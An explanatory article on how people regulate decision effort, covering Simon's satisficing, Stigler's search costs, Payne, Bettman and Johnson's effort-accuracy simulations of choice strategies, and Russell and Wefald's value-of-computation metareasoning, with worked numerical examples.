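# How people decide how much effort a decision deserves: the adaptive decision maker and resource-rational models

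## What it means to decide how much to think and search

People making a decision choose between options, and they also choose how much effort to put in: how much to find out, how long to think, and when to stop. Psychologists and economists have studied this second choice since the 1950s. They ask whether people put a sensible amount of work into their decisions, and how people could do so without first working out how much work would be sensible.

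Someone with two weeks to rent a flat in a new city might find eighty on a website that she can afford. For each one she could look up the rent, floor area, commute, heating bills and noise at night, then visit it, talk to the neighbours and read the lease. She is unlikely to do all of this for eighty flats. She might instead filter by rent, visit four and sign for the third. Besides choosing a flat, she has then decided how much effort to put into the choice, by filtering by rent, ignoring the heating bills and stopping after four viewings. She may have made most of these decisions without noticing.

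She can end up in a bad flat after a reasonable search, because the damp only shows in winter, or in a good flat after a careless one. So to judge whether people regulate their effort well, a researcher has to consider how much time and effort the search took and what more searching would probably have gained, not just whether they chose well.

According to two families of theory, people regulate this effort fairly sensibly. The decision researchers John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson proposed that people have several strategies for choosing, some laborious and some quick, and pick among them by weighing effort against accuracy. In later *resource-rational* models, further thinking or searching is worthwhile only if its benefit outweighs the time and effort it takes. Both build on an older argument about what it means to be rational with limited time and mental capacity.

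### Bounded rationality and satisficing

In 1955 the American social scientist Herbert Simon challenged the "economic man" of economic theory in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. This imaginary agent knows the options, can rank all the possible outcomes, and can calculate which option leads to the best outcome. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such calculations when a choice is at all complex. He treated the limits of mental calculation, like an animal's top speed, as constraints that a sensible plan has to take as given. He named this idea *bounded rationality* in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*.

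Simon's main simplification was to sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones. Someone selling a house, at 1955 prices, might settle on $15,000 as acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it. Simon called this cutoff the *aspiration level*, a term from psychology, and called the rule of taking the first option that meets it *satisficing*. The rule treats offers of $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory, though a rational seller ought to care about the difference. Simon replied that offers for a house often come one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. A seller offered $16,000 can't simply choose $25,000 instead, because that offer may never come.

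Simon used chess to estimate roughly how much work the rule can save. From a middle-game position, there are about 10²⁴ legal sequences for the next sixteen moves, eight by each player. Simon tried looking only for a clearly winning line and dropping any candidate move that failed to lead to one. In two test positions, this left fewer than 100 lines to examine.

The aspiration level rises when a searcher finds good options easily and falls when they are scarce, so even in a hard market she eventually finds something acceptable. A more persistent searcher may keep the standard and widen the set of options instead. A flat hunter who finds nothing with a short commute can accept a longer one or look in another district.

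Satisficing sometimes produces choices that look silly afterwards. In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) describes a traveller who wants a hotel room for under $150, within five miles of a conference, with at least three stars and a continental breakfast, and who books the first room that meets all four conditions. This traveller may pass over an excellent $100 room with a good rewards programme because it is six miles away, and then book a barely satisfactory room for almost $150. The lower price cannot make up for the extra mile, and the rewards programme does not count because it was not one of the conditions. Thorstad advises judging the booking and the method separately. The traveller had more reason to book the cheaper room, but satisficing may still have been a reasonable way to search.

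### When looking stops paying

Six years after Simon's paper, the economist George Stigler asked in *The Economics of Information* (1961) how many sellers a buyer should consult before buying. The question matters only because prices differ. In February 1959, for example, 27 Chicago dealers quoted between $2,350 and $2,515 for identical Chevrolets.

Stigler's simplest example has half the sellers charging $2 and the other half $3. A buyer who asks more of them can expect a lower best price, but each enquiry adds less than the one before:

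| Sellers asked | Expected lowest price | Expected saving from the last enquiry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.50 | – |
| 2 | $2.25 | 25 cents |
| 3 | $2.125 | 12.5 cents |
| 4 | $2.0625 | 6.25 cents |

A buyer should keep asking sellers for their prices until the next enquiry would cost at least as much as it is expected to save. Most of that cost is time. If each enquiry takes 10 cents' worth of time, a buyer who wants one unit should stop after three. A buyer who wants ten units saves ten times as much from each enquiry and should ask six sellers. Someone with a higher income, whose time is worth more, should ask fewer.

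This calculation fixes the number of enquiries in advance, but a buyer can do better by deciding after each one whether to continue. With the same prices and the same 10 cents per enquiry, asking exactly three sellers costs 30 cents on top of an expected price of $2.125, or about $2.43 in all. A buyer who stops at the first $2 quotation makes two enquiries and spends $2.20 on average.

Simon had already derived a rule of this step-by-step kind in an appendix to his 1955 paper. The seller of a house sets an acceptance price each day. The best price for today equals what the seller would get on average by refusing today's offers and setting the best prices from tomorrow onwards. If the house is certain to sell by some last day, the seller can work out the prices backwards from that day.

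Simon derived the rule but doubted that people could use it, because the seller would need nearly complete knowledge of how likely each offer is on every remaining day. Stigler conceded a version of this point, that a buyer who enters a wholly new market has no idea how widely prices vary and so no idea how much search is rational. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) objected on these grounds to pouring the theory of search back into "the old bottle of classical utility maximization". He thought a real seller starts with a high acceptance price, watches the offers and adjusts it until an offer is good enough, without calculating probabilities.

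Simon allowed that aspirations which keep adapting might, in the long run, lead to the same choices as a calculation that includes the cost of search, so in one respect the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. A person who stops searching at the right moment may therefore not have calculated anything, and an experimenter who finds near-perfect stopping has learned little about the thinking behind it. Some economists accept this because they follow what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Milton Friedman's *as if* method, on which a model can be good even if people only behave as if they were maximising. Simon, however, wanted to know the steps people actually take when they decide.

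### Three kinds of search decision

"Search" covers several activities, and people pay for them in different ways.

*Looking up facts about known options.* The flat hunter has a shortlist of five and must decide whether to check the heating bills, for which flats, and in what order. This search tells her more about the five flats without adding others to the list. How much she needs to know depends on how she plans to choose. She needs all the facts if she weights every feature by its importance and adds them up, but only the five commute times if she picks the flat with the shortest commute.

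In *sequential search*, a person inspects new options one by one. Someone looking for a flat can take it after each viewing or see another. A good deal depends on whether she can go back to a flat she has refused, which researchers call search *with recall*. She can in a slow market, but in a tight one the flat she saw on Tuesday has gone by Wednesday. The house seller and the car buyer both face decisions of this kind.

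*Searching in one's own head or visual field.* She imagines what a year in each flat would be like, tries to recall which street a friend warned her about, or scans a crowded map for the nearest station. The information is already in her memory or in front of her eyes, but finding it takes time and attention. Simon's chess player faces the same problem. Everything that could happen follows from the board and the rules, but the player can examine only a small part of it.

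A real decision mixes all of these, often within a minute. Experimenters usually study them separately, partly because they can set a price for looking up a fact or seeing another option, but find it much harder to measure the effort of imagining one more chess move. Claims that people plan or remember efficiently therefore rest on more assumptions than claims that they buy information efficiently.

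### Monitoring and adjusting one's own thinking

Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking. In the study of decision effort, *metacognitive self-regulation* means monitoring how one's thinking is going and adjusting it. The flat hunter monitors her thinking when she notices that she has read the same two listings five times and is no nearer a decision. She adjusts it when she tosses a coin to decide, or books a second viewing to settle the one point that still bothers her.

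Thorstad uses a puzzle to distinguish monitoring from adjusting. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Asked for the price of the ball, many people answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. The evidence Thorstad reviews suggests that people are aware they may be wrong, so their monitoring seems to work, yet they keep the quick answer anyway. Thorstad argues that this need not be bad control. A sensible policy checks quick answers often enough to avoid serious mistakes, but checking all of them would take too long, so it lets some errors through.

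If that is right, researchers can learn almost nothing from a single mistake about how well a person regulates effort. They need to look at many decisions and see whether people check more when errors are more likely or more serious.

Regulation also takes effort. In *Challenging some common beliefs*, the psychologists Bröder and Newell (2008) describe metacognition as "deciding how to decide". They think that it almost certainly uses mental capacity, and that decision researchers had neglected this.

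### The regress problem

Working out the best way to decide may take more time and effort than deciding, which is a problem for any theory in which people choose their effort rationally. The flat hunter could spend an evening estimating what each further viewing is worth to her, when she could have used that time to view two more flats.

In *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (2017), the cognitive scientists Lieder and Griffiths pointed out that, under most circumstances, fully comparing the advantages and disadvantages of every available strategy would take substantially longer than just using the most accurate one. A person trying to save effort would then do better to use the most accurate strategy than to compare them all in search of the right shortcut.

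A second difficulty gives the problem its name. Thorstad illustrates it with someone deciding how much to save for retirement this year. Before that, the person could decide how to think about it, say with a rule of thumb or a spreadsheet, and before that, how carefully to choose between the two. Each decision takes time and effort of its own, and the reason for including one level in the problem is equally a reason for including the next. The higher levels also look less and less like decisions people actually face.

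Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, noticed a version of this problem in the 1960s. Strictly applied, the theory requires someone who bets on a remote digit of pi to compute that digit, even if computing it costs more than the prize. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for such costs. He was inclined to believe that doing so would lead to a paradox, but could not prove it.

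Satisficing avoids part of the problem, because a satisficer never estimates how much time and effort further search would take. But choosing a good aspiration level is also a decision. Simon proposed that the level rises and falls with experience, and many later theorists have similarly proposed that people learn over time which ways of deciding work well. The regress is a serious objection to the idea that people calculate how much to think each time they decide, but much less so to the idea that they rely on a habit learned over hundreds of decisions, since the effort of learning it is spread over all of them.

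### How researchers observe search

Two people can rent the same flat after very different searches, so the choice alone reveals little about the effort behind it. Researchers therefore record how people reach a choice, which *Process-tracing methods in decision making* (Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) calls process tracing.

*Mouselab*, the standard tool for studying which facts people look up, is a computer display that lays out options and their attributes in a table and hides each entry in a box. Participants open the boxes with the mouse, and the program records which ones they open, in what order and for how long. When choosing a flat, one person may open every box for the first flat before moving to the second, while another may compare the rents of all the flats and never open the other boxes. Experimenters can also charge for each box. In the simulated stock markets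 that Bröder and Newell review, participants paid for facts about companies before choosing which shares to buy, so the experimenters could set the price of each fact.

Mouselab can show which information a person looked at or skipped, but not how they used it. It may also alter the search. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues warn that an unfamiliar format can influence how people acquire information. Opening a box also takes longer than glancing, which by Stigler's argument is a reason to look less.

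Eye tracking can show where a person looks, in what order and for how long while all the information stays in view, so it suits studies of quick glances and visual search. Researchers usually assume that people process what they look at, and Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues note that this assumption is still being examined. Response times can show that people take longer over one kind of decision than another, but during a long pause a person may be thinking hard or thinking about something else.

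In model fitting, the researcher writes down several candidate procedures, computes what each would choose, and finds the one that best matches a person's actual choices. This can be done even when the search leaves no visible trace, as in planning a chess move. It cannot rule out a procedure that nobody thought to include, and sometimes two candidates fit equally well. Bröder and Newell give the example of a person who starts looking up fewer facts. The person may have switched to a simpler strategy, or may be using the same procedure but demanding less evidence before settling on an answer. In 2008 they judged that the available data were not enough to tell which account was right. The person has cut back on effort either way, perhaps sensibly, but the difference matters a great deal for Payne, Bettman and Johnson's theory, which holds that people choose among distinct strategies.

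## The adaptive decision-maker theory and its computer simulations

By the late 1970s, decision researchers had good evidence that the same person decides in different ways on different occasions. Someone facing many options, for example, may first reject most of them on one criterion and then compare the rest carefully. To explain this variation, Beach and Mitchell (1978), in *A Contingency Model for the Selection of Decision Strategies*, assumed that people want the strategy that requires the least investment for a satisfactory result. They argued that the right strategy depends on the problem, the surroundings and the person. Their strategies ranged from formal analysis to flipping a coin or repeating an earlier choice. Payne (1982), in *Contingent Decision Behavior*, lists the eight variables in their model, which include how unfamiliar the problem is, whether the decision can be reversed,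 whether the person will be held accountable for it, and how much time and money are available.

Beach had already worked out how the selection might go. Christensen-Szalanski and Beach (1977), in *A Mechanism for Decision Strategy Selection and Some Implications*, supposed that each strategy a person knows has some probability *p* of leading to the correct decision. Its expected benefit is then:

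*p* × (value of a correct decision) + (1 − *p*) × (value of an incorrect decision)

The benefit of a strategy rises linearly with *p*, the probability that it leads to the right decision, and rises more steeply when more depends on being right. Effort also rises with *p*, because the model assumes that more thorough strategies are right more often. Christensen-Szalanski and Beach expected effort to rise at an increasing rate, since making an already thorough strategy slightly more thorough may take a lot of extra work. The person should choose the strategy whose benefit exceeds its effort by the most.

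They applied this to two ways of paying someone for a decision. One plan pays $1,000 for a correct decision and nothing for an incorrect one. The other pays a salary of $500 and a further $500 if the decision is correct. Suppose a quick strategy is right 60% of the time and takes $50 worth of effort, while a careful one is right 80% of the time and takes $200 worth. Under the first plan, the careful strategy earns $600 on average after subtracting effort, and the quick one earns $550. Under the second, the careful strategy earns $700 and the quick one $750. Both plans pay $1,000 in total for a correct decision, but under the second a correct decision pays only $500 more than an incorrect one, so the careful strategy is no longer worth the extra effort.

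The model also predicts that tired people will settle for simpler strategies, because tiredness makes every strategy harder to use. A deadline rules out any strategy that takes too long. If that includes the one a person would have preferred, offering more money for a correct answer should change nothing. Christensen-Szalanski and Beach claimed only that people consider the likely drawbacks and benefits of what they do, "however roughly and imperfectly", and act accordingly. They did not think that people consciously do these calculations.

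Payne took this cost-benefit account seriously but also considered a rival explanation. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had shown that people choose differently when the same options are described differently, for instance as gains or as losses. They compared this to the way an object looks different from different angles. If they were right, people would mostly be unaware that the wording influenced them, and paying them to be accurate would change their behaviour less than the cost-benefit account implies.

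The cost-benefit account also had a practical weakness, because nobody could say how much effort a strategy took or how accurate it was. Almost any choice of strategy could therefore be explained afterwards as a sensible compromise between effort and accuracy. Payne, Bettman and Johnson set out to measure both.

### The strategies, step by step

To measure effort, they broke each strategy into *elementary information processes*, which are basic mental steps such as reading a value, adding two numbers or comparing them. Counting these steps puts very different strategies on one scale. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had proposed such counts in their work on problem solving, and Oswald Huber and Eric Johnson had independently applied the idea to choice.

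Bettman, Johnson and Payne (1988), in *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice*, illustrate the counting with job candidates. Each candidate has a rating from 2 (poor) to 7 (excellent) on several attributes, and each attribute has a weight for its importance. One of their problems has four candidates and three attributes:

| Candidate | Leadership (weight 6) | Creativity (weight 4) | Experience (weight 2) | Weighted total |
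|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 7 | 4 | 60 |
| B | 2 | 7 | 2 | 44 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 3 | 66 |
| D | 5 | 7 | 2 | 62 |

The *weighted additive rule* multiplies each rating by its weight, adds up the results for each candidate and chooses the one with the highest total, which here is C. It uses every number in the table, and a high rating on one attribute can make up for a low rating on another.

*Equal weighting* adds up the ratings and ignores the weights. On this problem A and C tie with 15 points each.

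The *lexicographic rule* finds the attribute with the largest weight and chooses the candidate with the highest rating on it. Leadership matters most and C has the best leadership rating, so the rule chooses C without looking at creativity or experience. If two candidates tied on leadership, it would compare those two on creativity.

A fourth strategy, the *majority of confirming dimensions* rule, compares candidates in pairs and keeps the one that is better on more attributes. A beats B because it is better on two attributes and they tie on the other. A then beats C on creativity and experience. A and D are each better on the same number of attributes, but the rule breaks such ties by the last attribute, which favors A. The rule therefore chooses A, which has only the third-highest weighted total.

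Two more strategies need a cutoff for each attribute, meaning the lowest rating that will do. Bettman and colleagues show how these work with a second problem, whose candidates can be called E, F and G:

| | Leadership | Motivation | Creativity | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Cutoff | 7 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| E | 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| F | 7 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| G | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

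*Elimination by aspects* starts with experience, the most important attribute, and eliminates G for falling below the cutoff of 6. It then moves to motivation, where E and F both pass. On leadership, E scores 6, one point below the cutoff of 7, so E is eliminated and F gets the job. The weighted additive rule would have chosen E, with 112 points to F's 93.

*Satisficing* checks one candidate at a time against all the cutoffs and takes the first who passes. No candidate passes in this problem, because E fails on leadership, F on creativity and G on everything. Simon's house seller would then lower the aspiration level, but the simulations described below picked an option at random.

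### Counting and timing the steps

In the first problem, scoring candidate A with the weighted additive rule takes six reads (three weights and three ratings), three multiplications and two additions. Each of the other three candidates takes the same steps plus one comparison with the best total so far. That makes 24 reads, 12 multiplications, 8 additions and 3 comparisons, or 47 steps.

By the same counting, the lexicographic rule takes three reads and two comparisons to find that leadership has the largest weight. It then takes four reads and three comparisons to find that C has the highest leadership rating, 6, and three eliminations to remove the other candidates. The total is 15 steps (7 reads, 5 comparisons and 3 eliminations) for the same choice.

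Bettman and colleagues tested whether such counts correspond to real mental work. They taught six strategies to seven adults, who used each strategy in a separate session on twenty problems with two to six candidates and two to four attributes. The problems appeared in Mouselab, which opened only the box that the strategy required next and buzzed if the person stayed on a wrong one. Because the strategy determined which steps each person had to take, the researchers could estimate by regression how many seconds each kind of step added.

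Applied to the four candidates, their estimates give:

| Step | Seconds per step | Weighted additive: steps | Seconds | Lexicographic: steps | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 1.19 | 24 | 28.56 | 7 | 8.33 |
| Addition | 0.84 | 8 | 6.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Product | 2.23 | 12 | 26.76 | 0 | 0 |
| Comparison | 0.09 | 3 | 0.27 | 5 | 0.45 |
| Elimination | 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5.40 |
| Total | | 47 | 62.31 | 15 | 14.18 |

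On problems of this size, people actually took an average of 47.8 seconds with the weighted additive rule and 18.7 seconds with the lexicographic rule. The lexicographic rule was therefore about two and a half times as fast, whereas the totals in the table imply that it was more than four times as fast. Those totals leave out the regression's intercept and its adjustments for the person, the session and practice. Adding the same constant to both totals would not correct them, because one is too high and the other too low. The step times fit a large set of problems reasonably well, but they can be quite inaccurate for any one size of problem.

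Over the whole set, the number of reads alone explained 75% of the variance in response time. Adding the other kinds of step, each with its own duration, raised this to 84%. Letting the durations differ between strategies did not significantly improve the fit, which suggests that a multiplication takes about the same time in every strategy. This supports the central idea that strategies are different arrangements of the same few steps.

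Larger problems also slowed the weighted additive rule far more than the others. With three attributes, going from two candidates to six raised its average time from 24.6 to 162.4 seconds, while the lexicographic rule's time rose from 12.5 to 31.7 seconds. If people want to save effort, they should stop weighing and adding as the number of options grows, and many earlier studies had found that they do.

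People differed a good deal. With separate step times for each person, the model explained 90% of the variance in response time, and the share it explained in participants' own ratings of effort rose from 59% to 80%. Some people found arithmetic much harder than comparing numbers and others did not, so a strategy that saves effort for one person may not save it for another. In a final session, the seven participants could decide however they liked. The three for whom arithmetic was relatively slow spread their attention less evenly over the options and attributes, which is typical of shortcuts, though a sample of seven makes this no more than a hint.

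The study has some weak points. People made errors on 12% of the trials even though the program guided their search, and most of these errors came from the weighted additive rule and elimination by aspects. Strategies with many comparisons also tend to have many eliminations, so the regression could not properly separate the two, and neither the tiny estimate for a comparison nor the large one for an elimination means much alone. Response time and rated effort correlated at only 0.29, so response time is a poor guide to how hard a decision feels. Participants were also told which strategy to use, so they never had to choose one or work out how much each attribute mattered to them, and both of these may take effort in ordinary life.

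### Measuring accuracy

A strategy's accuracy is harder to define than its effort, because people want different things. Payne, Bettman and Johnson took the weighted additive rule as the standard, on the grounds that it uses all the information and lets strengths offset weaknesses. They then asked how far each shortcut gets from a random pick towards the best available option:

relative accuracy = (value of the option chosen − value of a random choice) ÷ (value of the best option − value of a random choice)

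"Value" here means the weighted total. Among the four job candidates, a random choice is worth 58 points on average and C, the best, is worth 66. A strategy that picked D, with 62 points, would score (62 − 58) ÷ (66 − 58), or 0.5. The best option always scores 1, random choice averages 0, and a strategy that does worse than chance scores below 0. One advantage is that near misses get partial credit, whereas counting only correct choices would make D and B equally wrong.

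Once they had both measures, the researchers could simulate the strategies on a computer. They wrote each strategy as a short list of if-then rules, ran it on randomly generated problems, and recorded the resulting choices and the number of steps each took.

In *Effort and Accuracy in Choice* (1984; journal version 1985), Johnson and Payne did this for gambles. A gamble has several possible outcomes, each with a payoff and a probability. The full calculation multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds up the results, as the weighted additive rule does with ratings and weights. Johnson and Payne compared this calculation with four shortcuts and random choice on 36 kinds of problem, using 200 problems of each kind.

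They varied two kinds of condition that Payne had distinguished in his 1982 review. *Task variables* describe the general form of a problem, such as the number of options or a time limit. *Context variables* depend on the particular values in the problem, such as how widely the weights or probabilities are spread and whether the set contains *dominated* options, which are no better than some other option on any attribute and worse on at least one. For someone looking for a flat, the task variables include her two-week deadline and the number of flats on the website, which is eighty. The context variables include whether rent matters far more to her than anything else and whether some flats are more expensive, smaller and noisier than another on the list.

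The best shortcut depended on how widely the probabilities were spread. One shortcut, equivalent to equal weighting, ignored probabilities and added up each gamble's payoffs. Another looked only at the payoff of each gamble's most likely outcome, much as the lexicographic rule would. When the probabilities were similar, adding up the payoffs scored about 0.87 and the most-likely rule about 0.74. The most-likely rule did better when the probabilities were widely spread, scoring about 0.9 compared with about two-thirds for adding up the payoffs.

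An earlier simulation by the psychologist Warren Thorngate had suggested that people can often choose well while paying little attention to probabilities. Johnson and Payne traced this result to the way Thorngate generated the gambles, which made the probabilities nearly equal, so a strategy lost little by ignoring them.

Dominated options also mattered. A rule that picks the gamble with the highest minimum payoff scored about 0.63 when dominated options were present and the probabilities were similar. It scored about 0.10 when Johnson and Payne removed those options, so nearly all of its apparent skill came from avoiding plainly bad gambles.

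The number of steps a strategy took depended on task variables, above all the amount of information, and hardly at all on context variables. Accuracy depended mainly on context. Someone who cared only about saving effort would therefore have no reason to change strategy when the weights become more unequal, because no strategy becomes easier. If people do change, and in the right direction, they must be responding to accuracy in some way. Payne, Bettman and Johnson then tested the theory by looking for such changes in experiments with people.

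### The 1986 simulation

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) ran a much larger simulation in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*. They gave each attribute the same weight for every option, so that the results would apply to ordinary choices such as flats or job candidates as well as to gambles. They tested ten rules under 288 conditions, with 200 problems in each. The conditions varied in the number of options (two, five or eight), the number of attributes (two, five or eight), whether the weights were similar or spread out, whether there were dominated options, the cutoffs (two settings) and the time limit (four settings, including no limit).

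Without a time limit, the main strategies performed as follows. The scores are relative accuracy, averaged over problems of different sizes:

| Strategy | Average steps | Similar weights, dominated options possible | Spread weights, dominated options possible | Similar weights, none dominated | Spread weights, none dominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted additive | 160 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
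| Equal weighting | 85 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Lexicographic | 60 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Elimination by aspects | 85 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Elimination, then weighted additive | 104 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Majority of confirming dimensions | 144 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Satisficing | 55 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

When the attributes had similar weights and the set included dominated options, equal weighting achieved 89% of the attainable accuracy in about half the steps. When the weights were spread out, the lexicographic rule achieved 90% in about 40% of the steps. Equal weighting does well in the first case because multiplying by nearly equal weights seldom changes which total is highest. The lexicographic rule does well in the second because, when one attribute carries most of the weight, the others seldom change which option is best. But each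 shortcut does much worse under the conditions that suit the other. A person who wants to be accurate without working hard therefore has to know several strategies and use the one that suits the problem, which is what Payne and colleagues mean by an *adaptive* decision maker.

Some shortcuts are poor choices in any decision environment. The majority rule, for example, takes almost as many steps as the weighted additive rule, and it does barely better than chance when no option is dominated.

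The combined strategy eliminates options by aspects until three or fewer remain, then applies the weighted additive rule to those. Someone who filters eighty flats by rent and then carefully compares the last three does much the same thing. The strategy beat every other shortcut in only one of the four kinds of problem, and only narrowly, but it never scored below 0.66.

Satisficing scored badly, though the test did not suit it. Unlike the offers for Simon's house, all the options were available from the start, so stopping at the first acceptable one saved some steps but passed up others the program could still have chosen.

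Payne and colleagues then set time limits by stopping the computer after 150, 100 or 50 steps. The weighted additive rule needs an average of 28 steps for two options with two attributes, and 400 for eight options with eight attributes. Fifty steps are therefore more than enough for the small problem, but only enough to evaluate about one of the eight options in the large one. When time ran out, the weighted additive rule chose the best option it had evaluated so far, and elimination by aspects chose at random from the options it had not yet eliminated.

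The tightest time limit cut the weighted additive rule's accuracy score from 1.0 to about 0.2. Payne and colleagues attach this figure to problems with similar weights and no dominated options, but their tabulated score for those problems is 0.12, and 0.23 is the average over all four kinds of problem. They report that elimination by aspects fell much less, from 0.69 to 0.56. The 0.56 is also an average over all four kinds, and their scores without a time limit suggest a starting point nearer 0.61, which would make the drop even smaller. Either way, elimination by aspects went from clearly less accurate than the weighted additive rule to more than twice as accurate.

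Payne and colleagues concluded that a hurried person does better to learn a little about every option than a lot about a few. Under the tightest time limit, elimination by aspects did best, or tied for best with the lexicographic rule, in three of the four kinds of problem. The exception was the kind with similar weights and dominated options, where equal weighting still scored 0.72. A later simulation, in *When time is money*, penalized delay without imposing a deadline, and the lexicographic rule was again very attractive.

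### From simulation to theory

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1993), in *The Adaptive Decision Maker*, built a general theory of strategy choice on this work. In the chapter *Deciding how to decide*, they describe using many strategies as an adaptive response by a mind with limited capacity and several goals. The first of their five assumptions is that people have a repertoire of strategies for problems of any complexity.

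The simulations support one part of this theory. They show which strategy would best balance effort and accuracy in a given situation, and that no single shortcut does so in every situation, but they cannot show that people use the best strategy. Johnson and Payne called it an open question whether people trade effort against accuracy at all, let alone optimally.

The simulations also don't show how a person would know which strategy to use. The researchers could compare strategies by running each on thousands of problems, but a person with one problem has to choose without that comparison. A glance may reveal that one attribute matters far more than the rest. But to find out whether any options are dominated, the person might have to read most of the table, which is much of the work a shortcut was supposed to save. Johnson and Payne recognised that this could lead to a regress, in which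 people must first decide how to decide. They thought that people seldom choose a strategy afresh and instead learn over time which strategies work in which situations.

The simulations also simplify effort by treating every step as equally demanding, so a multiplication counts the same as reading a number. Johnson and Payne defended this by weighting the steps with durations from other research, which gave effort scores that correlated at 0.97 with the simple counts. The later timing study gave the simplification less support, since a count of all the steps explained 75% of the variance in response time, no better than a count of reads alone. Because multiplication was the slowest step and only the weighted additive rule uses it, treating all steps as equal probably understates how much effort the shortcuts save.

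The counts leave out other kinds of effort. Payne and colleagues chose the cutoffs for satisficing and elimination by aspects in a pilot simulation, by finding the values that worked best over the whole set of problems. A person would have to spend effort finding good cutoffs. A strategy may also create more work later. Payne points out that elimination by aspects leaves no second choice, so if the chosen flat turns out to be gone, the flat hunter may have to begin again, whereas weighted totals would have given her a ranking.

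The computer could also use only ten rules, each from start to finish. Johnson and Payne doubted that people work this way. Citing earlier work by Bettman, they acknowledged that people may keep only fragments of strategies in memory and combine them as they go. They still thought that studying the rules in their pure form was a useful first step. But if people mostly improvise, there may be no clear answer to which strategy a person chose, and a theory would have to explain how the person chose each step.

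The simulations also measure effort and accuracy in different units. They can rule out a strategy that takes more steps than another and is less accurate. Among the remaining strategies, however, greater accuracy always requires more steps, and the results don't show how many steps a given gain justifies. With spread weights, the lexicographic rule scores 0.90 in 60 steps and the weighted additive rule scores 1.00 in 160. Whether the extra 0.10 justifies 100 more steps depends on what is at stake and what else the person could do with the time. Unless these are quantified, the theory is compatible with either choice.

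## Rational models of computation

Researchers in artificial intelligence also had to work out how much extra thinking a given gain is worth. A chess program can always examine more positions, but most of them won't change its move. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5, evaluated 200 million positions a second, while Kasparov played almost as well by evaluating about three a second. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) attribute this to people being very selective about when to think and what to think about.

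A program could be selective too if it could estimate what a computation is worth before doing it. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces this idea to 1968, when Matheson applied decision theory to choosing what to compute, and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed controlling chess search in this way. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a general theory of *metareasoning*, reasoning about which reasoning to do and when to stop. Their main statement of it is *Principles of metareasoning* (1991).

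In this theory, a computation is a kind of action that takes time but doesn't change the outside world, so it is useful only if it changes what the program does next. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a summary of a book chapter by Russell and Wefald, says a program should not compute when the delay would lose more than the computation would gain, or when the result could not change the program's choice.

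### The value of a computation

The *value of computation* (VOC) is how much a piece of thinking is expected to improve the final choice, minus the cost of that thinking. Both are measured in the same unit, which may be money, points or anything else the decision maker cares about.

Suppose option A is worth 50 for certain, and option B is equally likely to be worth 30 or 90. B is worth 60 on average, so someone who has to choose now should take B. Someone who can check B first will take it if it is worth 90, and will otherwise take A for 50. These two outcomes are equally likely, so checking raises the expected result from 60 to 70. Checking is worth doing if it costs less than 10. If it costs 4, its VOC is 6.

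The gain depends on A as well as on B, even though the check reveals nothing about A:

| Value of A | Expected result without checking | Expected result after checking B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 50 | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| 60 | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| 80 | 80 | 85 | 5 |
| 95 | 95 | 95 | 0 |

There is no point in finding out more about B if A is worth 20, which is less than B's lowest possible value, or 95, which is more than its highest, even though the person is just as uncertain about B as before. The gain from finding out more is largest when A is worth exactly what B is worth on average. A flat hunter should therefore spend her time on close rivals whose quality is still uncertain, not on learning more about a flat she will accept or reject anyway.

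An option that is not worth checking in one set of alternatives may be the best one to check in another. Hay and colleagues give an example with three options, in which each check costs 0.2. The first option is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, the second is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and the third has a known value. If the third is worth 0, the searcher should check the first option first. Checking the second is less useful because it would beat the third even at 0.25. If the third is worth 1, the searcher should start with the second option, because a result of 0.25 would now rule it out. A searcher therefore can't reliably choose where to begin by scoring each option separately.

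### Looking one step ahead

The simplest way to use the VOC is to treat each computation as if it were the last. The program estimates the gain from doing one more computation and then acting, and it stops when no single computation is worth the time it takes. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald built such a program for the board game Othello. It soundly beat a standard search program while examining significantly fewer positions, even though both evaluated positions the same way. They also showed that the single-step assumption is "untenable in general".

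For example, say A is again worth 50 for certain, and B is worth 40 plus two hidden amounts, each equally likely to be +8 or −8, so B is worth 40 on average. If the person checks one amount, B's average either rises to 48 or falls to 32. Both are below 50, so she takes A either way, and one check alone is worth nothing.

Checking both amounts can change her choice. One time in four, both are +8 and B is worth 56, which is 6 more than A. The two checks together are therefore worth a quarter of 6, or 1.5. A person who looks only one step ahead will never discover this, even if each check costs a penny.

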